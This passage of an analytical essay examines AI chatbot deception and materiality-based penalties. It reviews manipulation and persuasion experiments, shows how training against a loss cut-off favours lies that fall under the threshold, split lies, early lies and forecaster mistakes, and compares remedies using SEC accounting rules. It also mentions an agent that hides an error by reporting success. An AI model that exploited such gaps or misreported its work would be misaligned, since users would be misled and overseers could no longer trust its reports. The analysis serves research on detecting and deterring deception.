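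For purchases, people moved to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative assistant. The paper reports 28% for the neutral assistant in its results but 36% in its abstract, so the effect is between 24 and 33 percentage points. For emotional problems, the figures were about 42% with the manipulative assistants and 13% with the neutral one. These effects are large, but the choices were hypothetical, and false claims were only one of the assistants' tactics. The assistant with a list of manipulation strategies used fabricated information in about 4% of its responses about purchases and 2% of those about emotional problems.

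A much larger study at Google DeepMind comes closer to comparing honest with dishonest persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. One group read cards with one-sided arguments. A second talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to push one side without deceiving or inventing misinformation. A third talked to the same model with instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency.

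| Outcome | Cards | AI told not to deceive | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the investment fund being promoted | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Put bonus money into their chosen investments | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Switched to the health supplement being promoted | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Gave up bonus money to try a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

(The figures for switching cover only people who initially preferred the other option. The fund choice used imaginary money. The bonuses were real as far as participants knew.)

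In finance, having a conversation seems to have mattered much more than permission to manipulate. In health, the manipulative instructions raised switching by 14 points but hardly affected who gave up money. Neither contrast isolates the effect of false claims, because the instructions changed many features of the conversation at once and an appeal to guilt need not contain a false claim.

In a shopping experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), one in five products was secretly sponsored. When a chatbot promoted the sponsored products, 61% of participants picked one, compared with 22% when a search page displayed them prominently. Labelling the products and warning people that some would be promoted lowered the chatbot's figure only to 56%. The experiment compared ways of selling, so it can't show how many of those choices depended on a false belief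 about the product.

Not every experiment finds an effect. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes a study in which people decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to a malaria charity. Advice from an AI system or another person didn't change how much they gave. But with about 140 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about a third of a standard deviation or more. It could easily have missed an effect as large as Conlon and Schwardmann's.

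### The quiz that paid for correct answers

The best evidence about falsehood itself comes from *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone. Others chatted with a partner, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that argued for the right answer to some randomly chosen questions and the wrong answer to the rest. Participants knew that their partner's input might not be helpful.

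| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% |
| Claude argued for the right answer | 82.4% |
| Claude argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% |

These three conditions match the comparison cases in the section on regret. People were 15.1 percentage points less accurate after a misleading conversation than with no conversation, and 27.3 points less accurate than after a truthful one. Truthful help would therefore have raised their accuracy by 12.2 points over no conversation. The payoffs are also known, so the decision loss is easy to calculate. If a correct answer paid £1, a misleading conversation would cost people an average of 27p per question compared with a truthful one.

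DeepSeek v3 produced a similar drop in a follow-up, from 75.3% to 57.8%. But people's compliance with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, which suggests that some of them learned to discount what it said.

Even this experiment doesn't quite test materiality, because the researchers randomized the conclusion that Claude argued for, not a particular claim. Claude could argue for a wrong answer partly with true facts, and could change its tone as well as its content. The results show that misleading conversations change choices, but not which statement changed them.

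### What a direct test would need

A direct test would change one statement and keep everything else the same. For the batch of laptops in which half have new batteries, one group of shoppers would read that the battery is new, and another would read that it has a 50% chance of being new. A third group would read nothing about the battery, to show the effect of leaving the information out. Each shopper would then decide whether to buy the laptop with money they could otherwise keep.

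The difficult part is keeping the rest of the conversation the same, because a chatbot free to improvise will build further arguments on the false claim. The researchers would have to script the conversation or insert the claim at a fixed point. They would also need to match the tone as far as possible. Liu and colleagues found that people complied more when the persuader used words like "completely" and "totally", so a confidently worded falsehood could seem more influential than its content alone would make it.

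Comparing randomly assigned groups measures only the net change in choices. If the false claim leads 5% of shoppers to buy and puts off 3% who would otherwise have bought, perhaps because it sounds too good to be true, the groups' purchase rates differ by 2 percentage points even though 8% of shoppers changed their choice. For a simple claim about a battery, most changes probably go in one direction, but for a political claim they might not.

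Testing the same people twice avoids this problem. Each shopper chooses after the false statement, hears the correction, and can then choose again. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* came close to this design by letting participants reconsider whether to keep their product or take cash after learning which products were sponsored. But shoppers also learn from the correction that the chatbot misled them. Some will reject the laptop because they no longer trust the shop, and others will stick with their first choice to avoid admitting a mistake. Researchers can instead show each person several laptops, with false statements about some and accurate ones about others, as Liu and colleagues did with quiz questions.

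Researchers could also vary the price. The decision model predicts that the false claim will have the most effect at prices where shoppers switch between buying and refusing, and almost none when the laptop is very cheap or very expensive. If the claim also changed choices at other prices, something besides the stated belief about the battery would be driving them. Researchers could vary the shopper's trust as well. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the first four questions give participants an impression of how helpful an assistant is, and the last one measures how much they rely on it.

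The stakes in a direct test have to stay low, because researchers can't ethically trick people into refusing a medicine they need. They would also have to correct the false statement before any purchase became final. A direct test can therefore establish whether a claim about a battery is material, but researchers would still have to argue that the result applies to more serious choices.

### How many people it would take

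Small effects are worth detecting when a chatbot gives the same answer to millions of people, but they require large experiments. For two random groups in which shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of people buy, the number needed in each group is roughly

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 7.85 comes from two conventional standards: a 5% risk of reporting an effect when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

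| Change in the share who buy | People per group, starting from 50% | People per group, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9,800 | 3,800 |
| 5 points | 1,560 | 680 |
| 10 points | 385 | 195 |

A study would need about 19,600 people to detect a rise from 50% to 52%, or about 29,400 if it included the group who hear nothing about the battery. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the change. If half the participants skip the sentence about the battery, the average effect is half as large and the study needs about four times as many people.

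The DeepMind study had more than 10,000 participants, but only about 1,145 in each of its two AI groups for finance. The share of people who invested their bonus differed by 2.4 percentage points between these groups, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.6 to 6.4 points. The manipulative instructions might therefore have had no effect on this choice or a fairly important one.

Testing the same people under both versions requires far fewer participants. If 2% of them change their choice, all in the same direction, about 400 people are enough. If 6% change one way and 4% the other, it takes about 2,000. These figures assume that seeing one version doesn't affect how people respond to the other.

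Another option is to screen participants first. Suppose a few questions about price could identify the tenth of shoppers who are close to their switching point, and that this tenth includes everyone the lie affects. A 2-point effect among all shoppers would then be a 20-point effect among these, and a study could detect it with about 95 people per condition. The researchers would have to screen about 1,900 people to find those 190, which is still only a tenth of the original number. If the screening missed some affected shoppers, though, the study would underestimate the effect.

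A company has enough users to run a full-size test, but it shouldn't lie to 10,000 customers to do so. It could instead learn from mistakes its chatbot has already made. If it has to roll out a correction gradually for technical reasons, it can randomize which users get it first and compare their purchases with those of users still waiting.

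## The incentive to deceive where the predicted effect is small

An auditor can tolerate some mistakes from a materiality test when using it to decide which flawed answers to read first. The mistakes are more dangerous if a developer uses it to decide which falsehoods to penalise during training. Training makes whatever it rewards more common, so a falsehood that earns some reward and escapes the penalty will tend to spread.

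### A penalty with a cut-off

Suppose a false statement earns the system *g* more than the truth would have. The gain might come from a sale, a good rating from the user or anything else that training rewards. A forecaster, probably another model, predicts the user's decision loss, and the developer subtracts a penalty *K* if the prediction is above a cut-off *c*. The system's net gain from the falsehood is then

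- *g* if the predicted loss is *c* or less;
- *g* − *K* if the predicted loss is more than *c*.

With a cut-off of 5 and a penalty of 100, a falsehood that earns the system 1 leaves it 1 better off at a predicted loss of 4.9, but 99 worse off at 5.1. Below the cut-off, every falsehood with a positive *g* leaves the system better off than the truth would.

The number of such falsehoods depends on where the gain comes from. Suppose the shop rewards its chatbot only for sales commissions, so that the chatbot gains only through the buyer's choice. If the buyer would have made the same choice knowing the truth, the lie doesn't change the commission, and *g* is zero. Training then does not favour the lies that the test correctly exempts.

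This holds only if the test compares the lie with the truth and exempts no lie that changes a choice. Suppose the commission is 10 and the test exempts lies that cause an expected loss below 5. A buyer whose informed belief is 0.59 has an expected loss of 2.5 if a lie persuades them to buy, so the lie is exempt and earns the chatbot 10. The cut-off keeps each buyer's expected loss below 5, but the chatbot still gains by lying to everyone whose informed belief is between 0.58 and 0.6. If the test instead compares the lie with having no conversation, it exempts lies like the one to Ana, which earn a commission the chatbot would not have earned by telling the truth.

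A system can also gain without changing any of the user's choices. Someone who has already submitted a job application may give a higher rating to a chatbot that calls it excellent. A companion chatbot may keep people talking by claiming that it missed them. An assistant can save effort by saying it checked the shop's records when it only guessed, and the guess may be right. In these cases the predicted loss can correctly be zero while *g* is positive, so a more accurate forecaster wouldn't remove the incentive to deceive.

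A test that models only the user's decision also misses how a lie that hides an error can affect a developer's decision. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file, restores it and reports that everything went smoothly. The user loses nothing, but a developer who reads the report may decide to give the agent more access.

### How training finds the forecaster's mistakes

Even where correctly exempted lies don't benefit the liar, the forecaster will sometimes exempt a lie by mistake, and the liar then benefits only from lies exempted this way.

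Suppose the shop's chatbot could tell 1,000 different falsehoods. Of these, 900 change nobody's choice. Each of the other 100 turns a refusal into a purchase, which costs the buyer 25 and earns a commission of 10. The forecaster classifies 95% of each kind correctly.

| | Harmless falsehoods | Harmful falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| Available to the chatbot | 900 | 100 |
| Exempted by the forecaster | 855 | 5 |
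| Commission from each | 0 | 10 |
| Buyer's loss from each | 0 | 25 |

Only five of the 860 exempt falsehoods earn a commission, so training makes those five more common. Their average loss is 25. An auditor who samples all 860 at random before training will find an average loss of about 0.15 and may be wrongly reassured. The forecaster is still right about 95% of the original list, but the trained chatbot no longer chooses from that list at random.

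Trying out different wordings has a similar effect. Suppose a lie would cost the buyer 25, and the forecaster's errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Any one wording has about a 2% chance of a predicted loss below 5. But if the errors for different wordings are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one of 100 wordings will have a predicted loss below that threshold.

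These forecasters err equally in both directions. Real ones may underestimate the effect more often, because they will tend to miss later decisions, as well as options that appeal only to very confident users. The worst arrangement is probably to have the system forecast the effect of its own statements. If a low forecast spares it a penalty, training directly rewards low forecasts.

### Lies in parts, early lies and lost trust

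A system can also stay below the cut-off by dividing a lie into smaller claims. In the laptop example from the section on causal models, four small claims together led to the sale, but a test of each sentence by itself would clear all four. If one large claim draws a penalty and four small ones don't, training will favour the four small ones, even if no one plans this.

Testing each claim as it arrives catches the one that changes the decision, but only if the forecaster keeps track of the informed belief. Suppose the informed belief is 0.5 and earlier falsehoods have already moved the buyer to 0.58. A further claim raises this to 0.62, and the buyer makes a purchase with an expected loss of 25. A forecaster that uses 0.58 as the informed belief will estimate the loss at only 5.

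Timing creates a similar gap. In March, the chatbot falsely tells a customer who is only browsing that the shop replaces every battery. The customer has no decision to make, so the predicted loss is zero. In May they come back, remember the claim and buy a laptop without asking about the battery. The chatbot says nothing false in May, so a test applied only to the user's current choice finds no material falsehood in either month.

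If exempt lies become common enough for users to notice, they also reduce the value of true statements. Suppose a chatbot is 90% reliable about batteries and a buyer rightly trusts it. The buyer then catches it in several trivial falsehoods, can't tell which subjects the developer regards as trivial, and starts treating everything it says as 55% reliable. If the buyer's prior probability is 0.5, the value of the chatbot's answer falls from 37.5 to nothing. Because no single trivial falsehood changed a choice, a test that scored them one at a time would put their total harm at zero.

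Discounting can sometimes restrain the speaker. Dye's *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (2013) models a firm that must disclose material information and pays damages if someone later finds that it withheld any. Raising a low materiality threshold leads the firm to withhold more, but raising an already high one leads it to withhold less. Investors suspect that a silent firm is hiding bad news and mark down its shares, so the firm does better by disclosing. This depends on investors who know the rule and can adjust the price, whereas a first-time customer talking to a chatbot is unlikely to know what the developer exempts. Dye's model also allows the firm to keep quiet but not to lie.

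### The five per cent rule in company accounts

Financial reporting has had this problem for decades. Accounting standards let companies ignore immaterial items, and many managers and auditors came to treat any error below 5% as immaterial. In his speech *The "Numbers Game"*, Levitt (1998), then chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), accused some companies of deliberately recording errors within such a ceiling. When challenged, the companies answered that the amounts were too small to matter, and Levitt asked why they then worked so hard to create the errors.

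The answer was often that the errors lifted earnings to the figure analysts had forecast. Levitt mentioned a large company that missed its forecast by one cent a share and lost more than 6% of its market value in a day. If analysts expect 50 cents and the company earns 49, an overstatement of about 2% is enough to reach the forecast. Measuring the error as a percentage of earnings shows its size, but not whether it lifted earnings to the forecast, which is exactly where many investors seem to have had a switching point.

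The SEC's staff responded the following year with *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), which sets out the staff's views and is not a formal rule of the Commission. When the SEC published the bulletin, it cited the growing use of "immaterial" adjustments to manage reported earnings. The bulletin begins with a company whose errors together overstate its income by 4%, with no single item wrong by more than 5%. The staff accept a 5% threshold as a first step, but not as a substitute for considering the circumstances. A small error may well be material if it hides a missed forecast, turns a loss into a profit, raises managers' pay or conceals an illegal transaction.

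Several of the bulletin's instructions address the failures described above:

- Companies and auditors should consider each error separately and then all of them together.
- A second error can't cancel a material one. If a company materially overstates its revenue, an equal overstatement of its expenses doesn't cure the accounts, even though profit comes out right.
- Errors from earlier years count if they build up to something material in the current year.

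According to the accounting firm Grant Thornton's *SEC staff issues statement on assessing materiality*, SEC staff later reaffirmed the ban on offsetting errors, repeating that companies must evaluate each error individually, whatever the total.

The SEC staff also treat intent as evidence of materiality. Intent does not make an error material, but managers who misstate earnings on purpose presumably expect investors to care. Investors would probably also object to managers choosing a margin of error for every earnings figure. The staff add that an intentional error can be unlawful even if it is immaterial, because a separate law requires companies to keep their books accurate "in reasonable detail", judged by what prudent officials would accept in their own affairs. Companies don't have to spend heavily to correct small errors, but leaving a known error in place is unlikely to be reasonable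 if correcting it costs little.

### Keeping the threshold uncertain

If managers exploit a threshold because they know where it is, a regulator might make it less certain. *On the Real Effects of Changes in Definitions of Materiality* (Bagnoli, Godwin and Watts, Duke University, 2022) models this. A manager privately learns how the firm has performed and chooses what to report. Traders price the firm's shares after seeing the report, and the manager can then trade too. Misreporting can bring the manager trading profits and higher pay, but risks a penalty if it turns out to be material. In the model, the manager misreports less when the threshold is more uncertain.

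Suppose a manager gains 1 for each percentage point of exaggeration, up to 7 points, but incurs a penalty of 10 for exceeding the threshold. If the threshold is known to be 5 points, the manager exaggerates by exactly 5. If it is equally likely to be anywhere from 3 to 7, each point above 3 raises the chance of the penalty by 25 percentage points. That is an expected loss of 2.5 for a gain of 1, so the manager stops at 3. The uncertainty reduces the exaggeration but doesn't end it, because the first 3 points are still safe.

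With a penalty of only 3, the same uncertainty makes matters worse. Each point above 3 adds an average of 0.75 to the expected penalty, so the manager goes to 7. If the threshold were known to be 5, the manager would stop there.

Bagnoli, Godwin and Watts also compare real definitions. They read the "substantial likelihood" test from *TSC* as both looser and more certain than definitions based on what "could" influence users, and conclude that it permits the most material misreporting. This ranking depends on how they translate a few words into a threshold and a degree of uncertainty, so their general result seems more secure than their conclusion about any particular definition.

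Patterson and Smith (2003), in *Materiality Uncertainty and Earnings Misstatement*, add an auditor who decides how strictly to judge the evidence. If the auditor loses enough by approving materially false accounts, uncertainty about the materiality threshold makes the auditor stricter and managers overstate less. If the main burden is the extra work of investigating, uncertainty makes the auditor more lenient and managers overstate more. A developer with ten thousand doubtful conversations and a few human reviewers may be closer to the second case. A vague standard could give those reviewers a reason to approve most of the conversations.

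Chatbots also differ from managers because a manager has to know about a threshold to exploit it. Reward alone can make exempt falsehoods more common, even if the chatbot never encounters the rule, so intent is a less useful clue. The developer can look at the reward instead. A falsehood that became more common while the chatbot was earning sales commissions may well be changing what people buy. If the reward came from users' ratings, the falsehood's spread is much weaker evidence of an effect on their choices.

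Outsiders cannot see the pattern in a chatbot's falsehoods because they are scattered across private conversations, whereas a company publishes one set of accounts that analysts can compare with last year's. However, a developer can store those conversations and rerun them on simulated users with a claim removed, which nobody can do with a year of share trading.

### Whether the listener's loss restrains the speaker

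A penalty might matter less if speakers already avoided lies that do serious harm. The economist Uri Gneezy tested this with people in 2005, in experiments that Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg later reanalysed in *Deception* (2013). One player knew how much money two options would pay each player, and told the second player which option would pay the second player more. The second player, who knew none of the amounts, then chose. About 80% followed the advice.

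| Sender's gain from a successful lie | Receiver's loss | Senders who lied | Chose the same outcome when no lie was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 91% |

The last column comes from a version in which the first player picked an option directly, and that choice took effect 80% of the time. People were much less willing to lie than to take the same money openly.

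When the receiver's loss rose from $1 to $10 and the sender's gain stayed at $1, the rate of lying fell by about half. Battigalli and colleagues point out that a fixed dislike of lying can't explain this by itself. But willingness to take the dollar openly also fell, by 24 percentage points, compared with 19 for lying. Some of the restraint therefore seems to come from reluctance to cost someone $10, with or without a lie.

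Their own explanation is guilt that grows with the listener's disappointment. In their model, the sender's utility is

sender's money − *θ* × (amount by which the receiver's money falls short of what the receiver expected),

where *θ* measures how prone the sender is to guilt. Suppose the receiver expects $10. In the first row, the lie leaves them with $5 instead of $6, which adds 1 to the shortfall, so a sender who gains $1 lies if *θ* is below 1. In the second row, the lie leaves them with $5 instead of $15 and adds 5 to the shortfall, so only senders with a *θ* below 0.2 lie. In the third row the gain is $10, and everyone with a *θ* below 2 lies. This puts the three rates of lying in the right order.

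The model also explains why otherwise honest people can lie without remorse at a poker table, where nobody expects the truth. Gneezy, Rockenbach and Serra Garcia note that in experiments of this kind, some senders may tell the truth only because they expect the receiver to do the opposite of what they advise.

A brief search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that holds a language model's gain fixed and varies only the listener's loss, though several studies come close. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 models play a game in which the model chose an option and sent the other player a message about it before that player chose. Eleven models misrepresented their choice more often in this version than when the other player had already chosen and the message could have no effect. This fits the earlier point that lies that can't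 change a choice gain nothing if the choice is the only source of gain. Eleven models also misrepresented their choices more in the competitive game than in one where every payoff was zero, but that comparison changes both players' stakes, so it can't show how either player's stakes affect lying.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned public promises to nine models in six games and then let them act privately. The models broke the promises in 56.6% of scenarios. The researchers sorted each breach by whether it helped the model and whether it hurt the group, but they didn't vary the size of the harm separately. Because the models hadn't chosen their promises, some breaches may show only that a model disregarded someone else's words.

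Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, varied how much the speaker would lose by being honest. In one dilemma, giving a teammate credit for an analysis means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000, while the teammate's stakes stay the same. Models that answered immediately favoured the honest option about 80% of the time, but tended to become less likely to choose it as the loss grew. Reasoning first made them more honest.

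The closest evidence on stakes in general is correlational. An appendix to *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares ratings of how much is at stake in a situation with deceptive behaviour by the model Llama-3.3-70B. The two were clearly related in some datasets, but the researchers call the overall relationship "still very unclear".

Gneezy's payoffs would transfer easily to a shopping assistant that earns $1 more for recommending the wrong laptop, leaving the buyer either $1 or $10 worse off. If models behaved like the human senders, they would lie more often when the buyer stood to lose only $1. An exemption for small losses would then remove the outside penalty in the cases where models were most likely to lie.

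### What the remedies fix and cost

A *graded penalty* replaces the cut-off with a charge of *k* for each unit of predicted loss. This removes the reward for getting just below a line, but lying is still worthwhile if the gain *g* exceeds *k* times the predicted loss. With a commission of 10, a *k* of 5 deters a lie that loses a buyer 2.5, but not a lie to a nearly indifferent buyer who loses only 0.25. A lie with no predicted loss incurs no penalty, so the incentive to lie for ratings or to save effort is unchanged. The forecaster also has to predict the size of every loss, not only whether the choice changes.

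For a system trained on its average reward, an *uncertain cut-off* is equivalent to a graded penalty. If the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, a predicted loss of 4 exceeds it 40% of the time, so the average penalty is 0.4*K*. A predicted loss of zero never exceeds it. Uncertainty may still be useful for influencing the company that builds the system, because the company reads the rules and worries about them. But a company trying to comply can't be sure what the rule allows.

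If someone other than the speaker judges the impact, the speaker has no reward for understating it. Some evidence from accounting suggests that outsiders help. In *Materiality Judgments and the Resolution of Detected Misstatements*, Keune and Johnstone (2012) studied errors that companies detected between 2003 and 2006, and found that auditors' incentives to protect their reputations weakened the effect of pressure on managers from analysts' attention. But an outside judge usually knows less about the user, and the judges in Microsoft's audit disagreed widely about the same conversations.

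Independence also doesn't prevent training from exploiting the judge's mistakes if the judge's scores feed into the reward. The developer therefore needs a second judge whose scores are never used in the reward. This judge should assess the falsehoods the system tells after training, weighted by how often it tells them. In the example with 1,000 falsehoods, this would reveal the loss of 25, which is barely visible in a random sample of the exempt falsehoods.

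*Cumulative accounting* deals with divided and early lies. The developer keeps a running record of the false impressions each user has received and tests them together, always against the original informed belief. A helpful statement on another subject shouldn't cancel a harmful one, but a clear correction can close an entry if the user hasn't yet acted on the error, which gives the system a reason to correct itself. The record has to cover months of conversations, which seriously intrudes on privacy. Harmless rounding errors would also add up, so a fixed limit would eventually flag almost all frequent users.

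The remaining option is to make *no exemption for knowing falsehoods* and let materiality affect only their severity. The penalty is then

*f* + *k* × predicted loss,

where *f* is a flat charge for any statement that contradicts what the system had good reason to believe. This is the only one of the five remedies that deters lies with no effect on the user's choice. The flat charge has to exceed what the system can gain, however small the harm. If a lie can earn a commission of 10, *f* must be above 10, or above 50 if the developer catches only one lie in five. With a charge that large, even the five harmful falsehoods that the forecaster missed no longer pay.

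The developer then has to decide what counts as a knowing falsehood. A rule that covered only contradictions of records the system had read would reward it for not reading them, so the rule should also cover false claims to have checked something. Honest mistakes would not incur the fixed penalty, much as the SEC staff distinguish insignificant slips in routine bookkeeping from errors that managers know about and leave uncorrected.

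There is also an argument against punishing untruth too strictly. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) models a sender who wants the receiver to believe that something is valuable. The sender is penalized both for departing from the literally correct message and for leaving the receiver with a belief that differs from the sender's own. Each penalty grows with the square of the difference. The available language is imperfect, so the literally correct message contains some error.

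Suppose the shop grades batteries only by age, and the chatbot has information that one "Grade A" battery has worn out early. The chatbot will repeat the official grade if the penalty for departing from it is heavy, but disclose the wear if the penalty for misleading the buyer is heavy. In the model, raising the penalty for untruth reduces exaggeration but makes messages less informative if there is also a penalty for deception. Raising the penalty for deception does the reverse. Among policies that convey almost all of the sender's information, those that burden the sender least combine a high penalty for deception with some tolerance for untruth.

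But that tolerance is safe only because the receivers in the model know how much the sender exaggerates and correct for it, which many chatbot users don't do. Bertomeu and Cheynel also find that an extra penalty for messages that are both untrue and misleading can keep communication almost fully informative while barely reducing the sender's payoff. A developer could approximate this by applying the flat penalty to what a statement conveys in context instead of to its literal wording. The chatbot could then call the worn battery "closer to a B" without a penalty, but it would incur one for falsely saying it had tested the battery, even if the buyer planned to keep the laptop plugged in.
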